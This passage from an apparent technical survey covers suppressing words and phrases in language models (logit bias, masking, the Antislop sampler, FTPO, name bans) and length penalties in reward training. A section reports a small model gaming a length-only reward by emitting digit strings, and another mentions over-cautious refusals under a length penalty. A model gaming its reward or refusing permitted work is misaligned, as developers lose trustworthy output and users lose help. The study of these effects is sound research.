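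Moderate bias values need tuning. When OpenAI tried to get the word "microwave" into recipes, it found that a bias of 1 often had no visible effect and a bias of 10 inserted the word too often, so it settled on 5. At a temperature of 1, a bias of 5 multiplies the token's weight by about 150.

Bans apply to tokens, and the same word can be written with different tokens, so a ban can miss some forms of a word. OpenAI's example needs two entries to ban "time", because the word with a space before it and the word without one are different tokens. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an older post, shows a prompt for which a model gives " Paris" a probability of 41 per cent and "par" 13 per cent. Banning " Paris" completely would raise "par" to 22 per cent. If "par" is the start of "paris", the model can still give the banned answer in lower case.

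A ban can also block words that nobody meant to forbid. OpenAI shows that its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "ChatGPT" into "Chat", "G" and "PT", so a developer who wants to block the name with a logit bias has to penalise one of those pieces. A bias against "Chat" also blocks sentences that begin with the verb "chat", if the tokenizer uses the same token for it.

Banning the sequence instead of its pieces avoids this. MindNLP documents a rule that takes lists of tokens and prevents the model from sampling any list in full. Sequence bans can still catch harmless words that contain a forbidden one. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) mentions this problem for profanity. If a filter checks the text after every token, a ban on "hell" can stop "hello" before the model writes the "o". The sequence rule also acts late. When it blocks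 "PT", the model has already written "ChatG" and has to continue from there.

### Masking and conditioning

Blocking tokens one at a time, called masking, can give very different results from ruling out whole texts that contain the banned word.

Suppose a reply can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 90 per cent and leads to a banned word 99 per cent of the time. Opening B has a probability of 10 per cent and never leads to it. Neither opening contains the banned word, so with masking the model still picks A 90 per cent of the time. After A, the mask forces the model into a continuation that had a probability of only 1 per cent.

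The alternative is conditioning, which removes every text containing the banned word from the model's distribution over whole texts and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The permitted texts that start with A have a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1. After rescaling, A's share is 0.009/0.109, or about 8 per cent.

| Text | Before the ban | Masking | Conditioning |
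|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the banned word | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| A, then something else | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 92% |

Conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted texts, and *AdapTrack* (2025) uses this property as its formal goal. In the example, conditioning keeps B 11 times as likely as the permitted version of A, whereas masking makes A nine times as likely as B. A trained penalty on the whole response approaches the conditioned distribution as λ grows, if training reaches its optimum. Masking is close to that distribution only when every opening is about equally likely to avoid the banned word.

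Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the general rule. They study grammars, which are formal descriptions of the permitted strings, but their definitions cover any constraint that software can check from left to right. To sample correctly, each token's probability needs one extra factor:

Q(next token) ∝ P(next token) × c(text so far plus that token)

P is the model's own probability. The factor c is the chance that the model would finish with a permitted text if it continued freely from that point. In the example, c is 0.01 after opening A and 1 after opening B. Masking replaces every c above zero with 1, so an opening that almost never leads to a permitted text gets the same factor as one that always does.

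Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking, the model started with 0 about half the time and then had to produce 00000. Only 30 per cent of its strings ended in 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect of the same grammar on a model that gives all strings equal probability. Each of the 17 permitted strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

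Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every permitted continuation, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical. A simple alternative is to generate whole texts and discard any that break the rule. This samples from exactly the right distribution, but it can take a very large number of attempts. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule, a text of 200 tokens takes about seven attempts on average, and one of 1,000 tokens takes about 23,000.

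Park and colleagues developed a method that records which paths ended in forbidden strings and improves its estimate of c with every sample. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Its results on program-writing problems were mixed. On one, it found a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where it converged slowly, it found 69, compared with 363 for masking.

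Masking distorts the output more when the ban rules out more of the possible continuations. Melcer and colleagues measured this with a toy model that writes three-letter strings of A, B and C, with every string equally likely. When they banned one of the 27 strings, masking produced a KL divergence of 0.0075 from the correct distribution. When they banned eight of the nine strings beginning with A, the divergence was 0.38. A ban on a rare word in ordinary prose probably resembles the first case, because most openings are unlikely to lead to the word. A ban on a common letter is closer to the second.

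Melcer and colleagues also tested such a ban on open-ended writing. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, 25 prompts. Each prompt combined one of five tasks, such as writing a story or describing elephants, with an instruction to avoid one of the five vowels. Four AI researchers rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Quality (1–5) | Respects the intent of the ban (1–3) | Model calls per token of output |
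|---|---|---|---|
| No ban enforced | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Going back and rewriting | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

Without enforcement, every text contained the forbidden letter. Masking removed it, but the model often dropped letters from words or used Cyrillic characters that look like Latin ones. In the instructions for tying a tie without the letter "i", "inches" became "unches". These substitute forms arose without any training. Melcer and colleagues' own method goes back some distance after a banned letter appears and tries again, much as the Antislop Sampler does for phrases. It enforced the same ban and scored nearly as well as no ban at all, so most of the loss in quality under masking came from how masking enforced the ban. The test is small, though, with one rating per text, and few developers would ban a vowel.

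### When these penalties are worth using

In the same study, masking did no measurable harm to code. Melcer and colleagues used it to stop a 15-billion-parameter model from calling functions that do not exist. On the tasks where a ban changed any of the outputs, 22.1 per cent of the masked programs passed their tests, compared with 21.4 per cent of the unconstrained ones. Going back and rewriting instead of masking raised the figure to 25.9 per cent.

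A penalty on tokens can also help when an answer has to take a fixed form. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) tested penalties between 0 and 1 on multiple-choice questions. Gemma3 1B, a small model, started with almost no correct answers and roughly caught up with a similar-sized Llama model at the highest penalty. Guessing would have scored better than the model did at first, so its original problem was probably the form of its answers more than its knowledge. The effect varied between models, and the finding has little bearing on prose, which has no short list of acceptable tokens.

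A repetition penalty is most justified when a model gets stuck in an endless loop. The loop makes the answer useless, so even a crude penalty may be an improvement. Ginart and colleagues document such a loop from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, in the code editor Cursor. They also note that recent chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding, but that open reasoning models still loop at low temperatures. Many developers of chat products would therefore risk damaging names and terms for little benefit if they left the penalty on by default.

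These methods need no training data and add little computation. Even Ginart and colleagues' sequence penalty, which is more complex than the standard ones, slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.03 per cent. Developers can also change the setting for each request. For example, they can apply a presence penalty, which may help a model come up with 50 different product names, then set it to zero for a summary of a lease.

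## Banned words and phrases, and what takes their place

Most bans on wording begin when readers complain, for example, that a model names every heroine Elara or keeps writing what a thing is not before writing what it is. Someone adds the wording to a list, which then goes into a prompt, a sampler or a training run, and the wording usually becomes rarer. Researchers have measured that drop far more often than they have measured what the model writes instead.

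### From complaint to list

Raw counts are a poor guide to which words and phrases to ban, because the most common words in any text are harmless. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need" and recommends comparing a model's prose with human writing for a similar purpose and audience.

Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts, then divided the frequency of every word and short word sequence by its frequency in human text. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as it appears in human text. For "heart hammered ribs", a sequence with the function words removed, the ratio was 1,192. To make the list, an expression had to appear in responses to at least three different prompts, which excluded names and phrases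 specific to one story. Their published settings for a list of 2,000 patterns take 1,000 words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences.

The ratio measures how unusual an expression is in human writing, not whether it spoils a sentence. When the researchers compared 67 models, "flickered" was among the most overused words for 98.5 per cent of them, and "leaned", "nodded" and "whispered" were for more than two thirds, but novelists need all these verbs. The list also depends on the genre, and Paech and colleagues warn that professional writing would produce a different one.

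Sentence patterns are harder to list than words, because no fixed string identifies them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted antithesis in computational-linguistics papers. The phrase "rather than" was easy to find. For the pattern "X, not Y", a human check of a small sample found that only 35 per cent of the matches in papers from 2019 were real instances, against 75 per cent in papers from 2026. Boggia (2026) had a similar problem in Italian, described in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, an essay on the "not X, but Y" family. His detector was right about 82 per cent of the passages it flagged in text by models, but only 17 per cent of those it flagged in text by people. A developer who tests a pattern only on a model's output will therefore overestimate its accuracy, and using it to filter training data that people wrote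 will remove many sentences that don't contain the pattern.

### Telling the model to stop

The simplest way to ban a text feature is to add an instruction to the prompt. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested this kind of ban on em dashes. Four models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions, then with an instruction to avoid headings, bullet points and other markdown formatting, and finally with "Do not use em dashes" added to that instruction. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

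| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Formatting ban | 8.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Formatting and dash ban | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Two of the models kept using dashes after being told not to. In three longer essays written under the explicit ban, GPT-4.1 still used 6.97 per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped nearly all its dashes under an instruction that never mentioned them. Freeburg thinks the dash is left over from markdown habits, which would explain the drop, though the samples are too small to settle it. Eight published essays by human writers had between 0.33 and 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words, so the two models that followed the ban used them at a lower rate than any of those essays.

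Freeburg counted only em dashes in these essays, so the figures don't show whether the models switched to semicolons or spaced hyphens, or whether they stopped tacking one thought onto another. The evidence about replacements is mostly anecdotal, and often the only evidence for the drop itself is a company's claim. Digital Trends' *chatgpt finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* reports a November 2025 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced, without giving measurements, that ChatGPT now obeys users who forbid em dashes in their custom instructions.

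The wording of the instruction makes a large difference. Boggia found that one line in the prompt cut "not X, but Y" phrasing in Italian by between a half and nearly three quarters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested a general request to avoid clichéd character names on 20 models, and it did not reduce repetition. Names became slightly more repetitive in 13 of the models, a difference that could be chance. An explicit list of forbidden names did reduce repetition.

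### How AntiSlop works

An explicit list can also go into the software that generates the text, where the model has no opportunity to ignore it. The Antislop Sampler that Paech and colleagues built acts only once a whole listed expression has appeared, so a ban on "catatonic" leaves other words that begin with the token "cat" alone. Once it has gone back to the expression's first token, it lowers that token's probability by a set amount:

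p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0, which leaves the probability alone, to 1, which in practice bans the expression. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The rule cuts "Tapestry" by a factor of 100, to 0.0099. The sampler considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the leading one, and "Mural" is about a twentieth as likely, so the sampler picks "Tapestry". In an ordinary story, where other words fit almost as well, the same cut would usually remove it. With s at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 per cent of listed expressions from normal writing and still allowed them in full when prompted for them by name.

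Going back slows the sampler, which produced 69 per cent less text per second with a list of 1,000 patterns and 96 per cent less with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, since few users would need such long lists, but they also train the ban into the model because of the slowdown.

Their training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), teaches the model about one position at a time. An example might be a story that has reached "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected next token is "Elara", and the preferred ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Training minimises a sum of three terms:

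L = L_pref + a L_target + b L_other

The first term depends on Δ, the lead of each preferred token's logit over the rejected token's. It is a weighted average of log(1 + e^(m−Δ)), where m is the lead the developer wants, and a token's weight shrinks to zero once it has that lead. L_target penalizes the squared movement of the preferred and rejected logits away from their starting values, beyond a small tolerance. L_other does the same for every other token in the vocabulary, with no tolerance. The constants a and b set the strength of these two penalties.

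These restraints matter because the tokens to be suppressed are often the ones the model rates most likely, so training has to lower their probability a lot. Effectively disabling the cut-off at m lowered the writing-quality score from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100, and the output degenerated into single repeated words. Removing the penalty on the preferred and rejected logits lowered the score to 39.7. Raising that penalty to eight times its default preserved the quality but removed only 56 per cent of the listed patterns.

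Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected text, using the same data for both. DPO raises one preferred token per example, while FTPO raises several, and DPO has no cut-off.

| Gemma 3 12B | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality (0–100) | Long stories (0–100) | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
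| Unmodified | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Lexical diversity combines several measures of how varied the vocabulary is. The sampler did best, suppressing every listed pattern with no loss of quality. Token banning did worst, with a quality score of 28 on the longest list. Paech and colleagues (ICLR 2026) call it unusable for lists of 2,000 or more patterns.

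DPO's loss of quality is partly due to its settings. The table uses a β of 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising β to 1 reduced the loss of quality to under 1 per cent, but DPO then removed only 75 per cent of the patterns, compared with 94 per cent for FTPO on the same data. FTPO still performs better, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests. FTPO worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which was prone to repetition after this kind of training. The researchers restricted training to the model's output layer and removed 66 per cent of the patterns.

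Language models assigned both quality scores. The share of patterns removed counts only patterns on the list, so a model that swapped "shimmered" for "glimmered" throughout would get full marks for suppression. The pipeline can build a new list after the first ban and add any patterns that have since become common, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list set the number of later additions to zero.

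### The names that replace Elara

Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German, extracted the characters' names, and compared several ways of making the names less repetitive. One was to ban, in the prompt, the 20 names each model had used most.

Their main measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

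SR = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of named characters, and c_i is the number with name i. The sum has one part for known names, which made up at least 2 per cent of the model's characters before any intervention, and another for all other names. If a ban removes the problem, both parts fall. If it only moves the problem to other names, the first part falls but the second rises.

Without a ban, the average SR was 7.3 per cent, nearly all of it from known names. The ban cut their contribution from 7.0 to 0.2 per cent, but the contribution from other names grew from about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. Under the ban, Gemma 3 27B called 44 characters Hemlock, Ministral 3 14B switched from Elias to Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 35B switched from Elara to Zog. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another.

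By the paper's own averages, the new names are less concentrated than the old ones, although it also says they are just as concentrated. Total repetition fell by more than three quarters, and the most frequent name's share of all characters fell from over a fifth to 8 per cent.

The names became stranger after the ban. In English, the share of characters whose first names appear in official registers of real names fell from 52 to 20 per cent. In German, it fell from 43 to 9 per cent. A reader who complained about Elara presumably wanted more believable names, but most of the replacements were less believable.

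The ban backfired for Llama 3.3 70B, which had used proper names in only 12 per cent of its stories. When given a list of forbidden names, it began naming its characters, calling 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its SR rose from 2.8 to 8.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that the ban signalled that names mattered.

Training a ban into the model didn't prevent substitution either. A Gemma model in the study, which Paech and colleagues had trained with FTPO, avoided the names on its original list but used other names more often. When the researchers also banned its 20 most common names in the prompt, it switched to Fitzwilliam. The same training halved the repetitiveness of the model's opening phrases in English, but its most common Spanish opening remained just as common.

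Lexical diversity, one of the checks on FTPO, would probably not have detected these changes in names. Across the naming experiments, vocabulary measures hardly changed, regardless of what happened to the names. A character's name is a tiny part of a story's vocabulary, even when the same name appears in one in five stories.

The intervention that worked best tracked the names the model had already used instead of relying on a fixed list. The model wrote the story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names and stated a probability for each. Software multiplied each probability by exp(−λs), where s measured how common the names had been in the model's earlier stories and in the current run. This is the same exponential factor as in the reweighting formula, applied to a feature of the whole collection. The strictest version, which also rejected sets containing a name at or above 2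 per cent, reduced the SR to 0.4 per cent. The SR was already down to 0.8 per cent with λ at zero, when no name was penalised, so most of the improvement came from asking for alternatives.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that the method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as plain generation and made two-part names such as Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne much more common, raising them from 3–5 per cent of names to about 40 per cent. The SR counts those two as different names, and counting only first names raises the strict version's figure from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent. Three readers who compared pairs of stories without knowing the method showed no significant preference between this version and the unmodified stories, but the test was too small to detect a modest preference.

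No study has followed synonyms as closely as this one followed names. The researchers hypothesize that banning "shimmer" would make "glimmer" more common. The nearest evidence comes from academic writing, where language models now do some of the drafting. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in the abstracts of new papers soon after researchers named them as signs of machine writing in spring 2024, while "significant" kept rising. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 such words in papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, eleven of them had more than doubled from their 2021–2022 level, and by 2026, seven of the eleven had fallen below it. The shifts toward denser word choice and a wider vocabulary, which nobody was trying to hide, did not reverse.

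The study of the conference papers attributes the decline in publicised words to newer models that produce them less often. It considers it unlikely that authors deleted these words, since only some of the publicised words became less common. Neither explanation covers what the developers did to those models, so the pattern shows only that well-known words can disappear while lesser-known traits of the same style remain.

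### Good uses lost with the bad

Writers can easily do without an invented name, but banning a common construction restricts them more. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that "rather than" rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 to 0.99 in papers from 2026. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses without knowing where they came from. They found almost none of the older uses annoying and about one in ten of the newer ones. A ban would therefore remove roughly nine inoffensive newer uses for each annoying one. The two also seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. Yet the phrase is so frequent that about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed a given reader.

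In the annoying uses, the writer was harsher about the rejected alternative and more often rejected a position that no competent author would hold. A text pattern can't detect these differences, though a judge model might.

*Not X, but When* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a contrastive construction in Mandarin. Five models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as people did. In a sample of 307 uses by models, the researchers classed 45.9 per cent as substantive and 52.8 per cent as optional. Among 33 human uses, 63.6 per cent were substantive. The models overused the construction, but a blanket ban would remove nearly as many substantive uses as optional ones.

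Boggia compared English texts by three Claude models with human ones. In speeches, the models used the "not X, but Y" family about twice as often as people (33.5 against 14.9 per 10,000 words), but in informal answers to questions they used it far less (1.3 against 8.2). The samples were small, and neither gap would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres tested. If the second gap is real, a universal ban would move casual answers further from human writing. Boggia argues for matching the human rate in each genre. He trained a small add-on for an Italian model that removed the construction almost entirely at full strength, and its strength can be turned down until the rate is about right.

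Two 2021 papers, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by Welbl and colleagues and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* by Xu and colleagues, found that methods for suppressing toxic wording also made models worse at handling text about minority groups and text in their dialects. Xu and colleagues traced the harm to accidental correlations in the data used to define toxicity, which is another case of the covariance effect. If a group's name often appears in abusive comments, a penalty on text that resembles those comments also makes harmless sentences with that name less likely.

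Lists of overused phrases could do similar harm, since they rank expressions by how rarely they appear in a chosen set of human texts, and expressions from a dialect missing from that set will look overused. Paech and colleagues warn of the risk of suppressing legitimate dialects and minority styles, and recommend that people review any list before use. Their benchmarks cover knowledge, arithmetic and fiction, and none compares dialects, so the size of the risk from such lists is unknown.

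### Banning the goblin or removing its cause

Banning an expression doesn't remove whatever led the model to use it. OpenAI eventually both banned its models' mentions of goblins and removed the cause, which it could do because it had traced the habit to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality.

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI first noticed that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming. The words became more frequent again with GPT-5.4, and the company then checked which users were getting them. Responses in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin".

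The other third appeared in responses where nobody had asked for that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although only the Nerdy responses earned the reward. OpenAI describes how the habit could spread further. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. When developers reuse those answers as examples in later training, the model learns the word as part of its normal style. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

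OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned them more than its predecessor did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against goblins to the text the model receives before each task in Codex, its coding tool. The instruction hides the habit but doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who want the mentions back.

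For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. That should avoid the balloon effect, because nothing in training would then favour a new creature over an ordinary metaphor. This is an inference from how the effect works, and OpenAI's post gives no figures for a model trained after both changes. The filter was itself a ban, applied to data. If OpenAI had kept the reward, the reward could still have favoured whimsical animals that weren't on the filter's list.

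The same reasoning applies to "rather than", but its cause is harder to remove. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that people and models who rate answers for preference data favour responses with the construction, that open reward models do too, and that telling a model to be honest makes it use the phrase more. They conjecture that the habit is a side effect of training on comparisons between two responses, where a response can gain from ruling something out but the harm of repeating the phrase across a whole text isn't measured. They expect that if only the phrase were banned, models would do the same thing in another form. OpenAI could switch off the Nerdy reward because it served a single personality, but the preference for contrast is spread over thousands of ordinary judgements about which answer is better.

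## Length penalties on answers

Reward models learn to score long answers higher, much as they do with contrast, because people who compare two answers tend to choose the longer one. Singhal and colleagues documented this in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) and tried to correct it by balancing the comparison data for length. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements about long answers to questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, according to Lamparth and colleagues. The reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Most of what the model had learned about those choices was apparently length, or something correlated with it.

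Training can still make answers much longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the open chat model Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward model, without penalising length. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of demanding user requests, its mean answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, so training did more than add padding. The smaller Qwen3-4B's answers on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

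A developer who sees such growth in length has good reason to penalise it. But reward models' preference for longer answers is partly justified, because a longer answer can be more complete. Not every reward model has this preference. Lamparth and colleagues tested five on AlpacaEval prompts, and one gave slightly lower scores to longer answers to the same prompt.

### A reward for length alone

The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small experiment in which the reward depended only on length. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, was trained to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from that target, so a 50-character summary scored −30. Training compared eight summaries at a time and used a very weak KL term (β = 0.001).

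The model never learned to write short summaries. Before it had seen 1 per cent of the training data, it was answering every post with a string of random numbers that ran to the software's limit of 256 tokens. All eight responses in a group then had the same length and reward, so every advantage was zero. Only the KL term still affected the policy, and the reward stopped improving.

This result seems strange for a reward that favours 20 characters. It probably arose because the reward counted characters while the limit counted tokens. A token of English prose averages about four characters, so a rambling summary that runs to the limit has around 1,000 characters and scores about −980. A response of 256 single-digit tokens has only 256 characters and scores −236. Writing digits would therefore have raised the score considerably, and training may have reinforced it before the model had sampled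 many summaries that stopped early.

The post's suggested remedies include a lower token limit, a stronger KL term and a judge that penalises incoherent text. The experiment was a single run that used length as the entire reward, which a developer of a chat product would not do. Developers usually subtract a length penalty from a score that reflects quality.

### A length penalty in chat training

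Lamparth and colleagues took that approach in their length-penalty experiment, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied user requests. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and colleagues also used. GRPO compared four answers per prompt, each at most 256 tokens long, after subtracting λ points per 100 tokens from each answer's score. The researchers ran the 600 training steps four times for each of the three values of λ, using different random seeds.

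They then asked each trained model 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which require free-form answers, and had it state the probability that its answer was right. They also asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the answer is a single letter. The table gives averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
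|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

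Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, computed within ten bands of confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The model became more overconfident, mainly because it was wrong more often. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, its stated confidence rose by 4 points while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15, so the gap between them grew from 24 to 43 points.

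The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens on average. At λ = 4, average length was close to its level before training, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. Clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which made answers shorter than they were before training. Lamparth and colleagues regard λ = 4 as an intermediate stage and think more runs would have made the effect significant. Their data also fit the possibility that a mild penalty, just large enough to cancel the growth in length, does little harm.

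The runs without a penalty show that ordinary training did not cause the damage, but any equally strong extra term might have caused it by outweighing the reward model's score. A run with a large penalty on an unrelated feature would test this.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the length that hedges add. A phrase such as "I may be wrong about this" uses tokens, so the penalty lowers the reward for including it. Earlier studies that they cite found that reward models score the same answer higher when it states more confidence, and may score a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one. Dropping the hedge therefore raises the reward model's score and reduces the length penalty. The researchers did not test directly whether the reward model's higher scores for confidence drove the change. Their explanation also fits the more confident answers better than the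 wrong ones, since leaving out a hedge doesn't change which author a model names when asked who wrote a novel.

Refusals could account for some of the lost accuracy, because they are short and would not count as right answers. Lamparth and colleagues think this is unlikely, but they did not measure refusals. They cite another team's test of a length penalty on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. In that test, quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal. That team based its description of the refusals on examples and did not compare how often models refused with and without the penalty. Still, over-caution is almost the opposite of overconfidence, so knowing that a developer has penalised length is not enough to predict which fault will follow.

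### When confidence is a fault

This result counts as bias substitution only if confidence is a spurious feature, meaning one that doesn't affect true quality once the other features are fixed. That assumption is reasonable for factual accuracy, because writing "certainly" doesn't make an answer right, but it is less reasonable for usefulness. For example, if a model names capital cities correctly 99 per cent of the time but adds to each answer that it may be mistaken, a penalty that removed the warning would raise the model's expressed confidence and make its answers more useful.

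A rise in average confidence does not by itself show harm. Calibration error and AUROC are better evidence because they compare confidence with correctness, and both got worse at λ = 8. The model's stated confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right, which is a fault no matter how assertive answers should sound.

These measurements concern a number that the model gives when asked. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish this number from an assertive tone. They did not count hedges in the answers to UltraFeedback prompts or have anyone rate those answers, so the experiment does not show whether the shorter prose was better or worse to read.

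### Six outcomes of a correction

The researchers sort corrections by comparing a policy trained with the correction to one trained without it. Their scheme, shown in the table, extends the distinction between substitution and overcorrection to every combination of quality and drift.

| True quality | No other spurious feature drifts | Another spurious feature drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
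| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The runs at λ = 8 count as harmful substitution if TriviaQA accuracy is the measure of true quality, but as neutral substitution if MMLU accuracy is. They would count as overcorrection if confidence were not listed as a spurious feature. The scheme helps state a claim precisely, but a developer has to choose the quality measure and the list of spurious features before using it.

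Developers often evaluate a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses written in advance. They commonly measure how often the model ranks the response people preferred over the alternative. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the set includes the true quality of every response.

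Their proof uses a simple case in which every response has three numbers, which can stand for its length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from it. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set. The proof then uses the two rewards to train four starting policies, which differ only in how length correlates with the other features among their own responses. The covariance formula implies that removing the reward for length shifts each of the other features by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. The table uses β = 1 and measures each feature in standard deviations.

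| Starting policy | Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Policy A's long answers tend to be worse than its short ones, so training improves when the reward stops favouring length. Policy D's long answers tend to be better, and the same correction makes its answers worse. (Confidence falls in rows B and C because the long answers there are the confident ones. If long answers contain more hedges, the correlation is negative and confidence rises.)

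All four rows use the same audit set and the same two versions of the reward, so any score computed from these is the same in every row. Adding more responses or features to the audit set doesn't solve this, because the set still contains no information about what a particular policy writes.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't prove that they are common. In practice, audit scores have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on an audit benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of training.

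The theorem also assumes that the audit responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, a developer can estimate what training will do by reweighting them with the formula for the best policy. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

### Measuring what the trained policy writes

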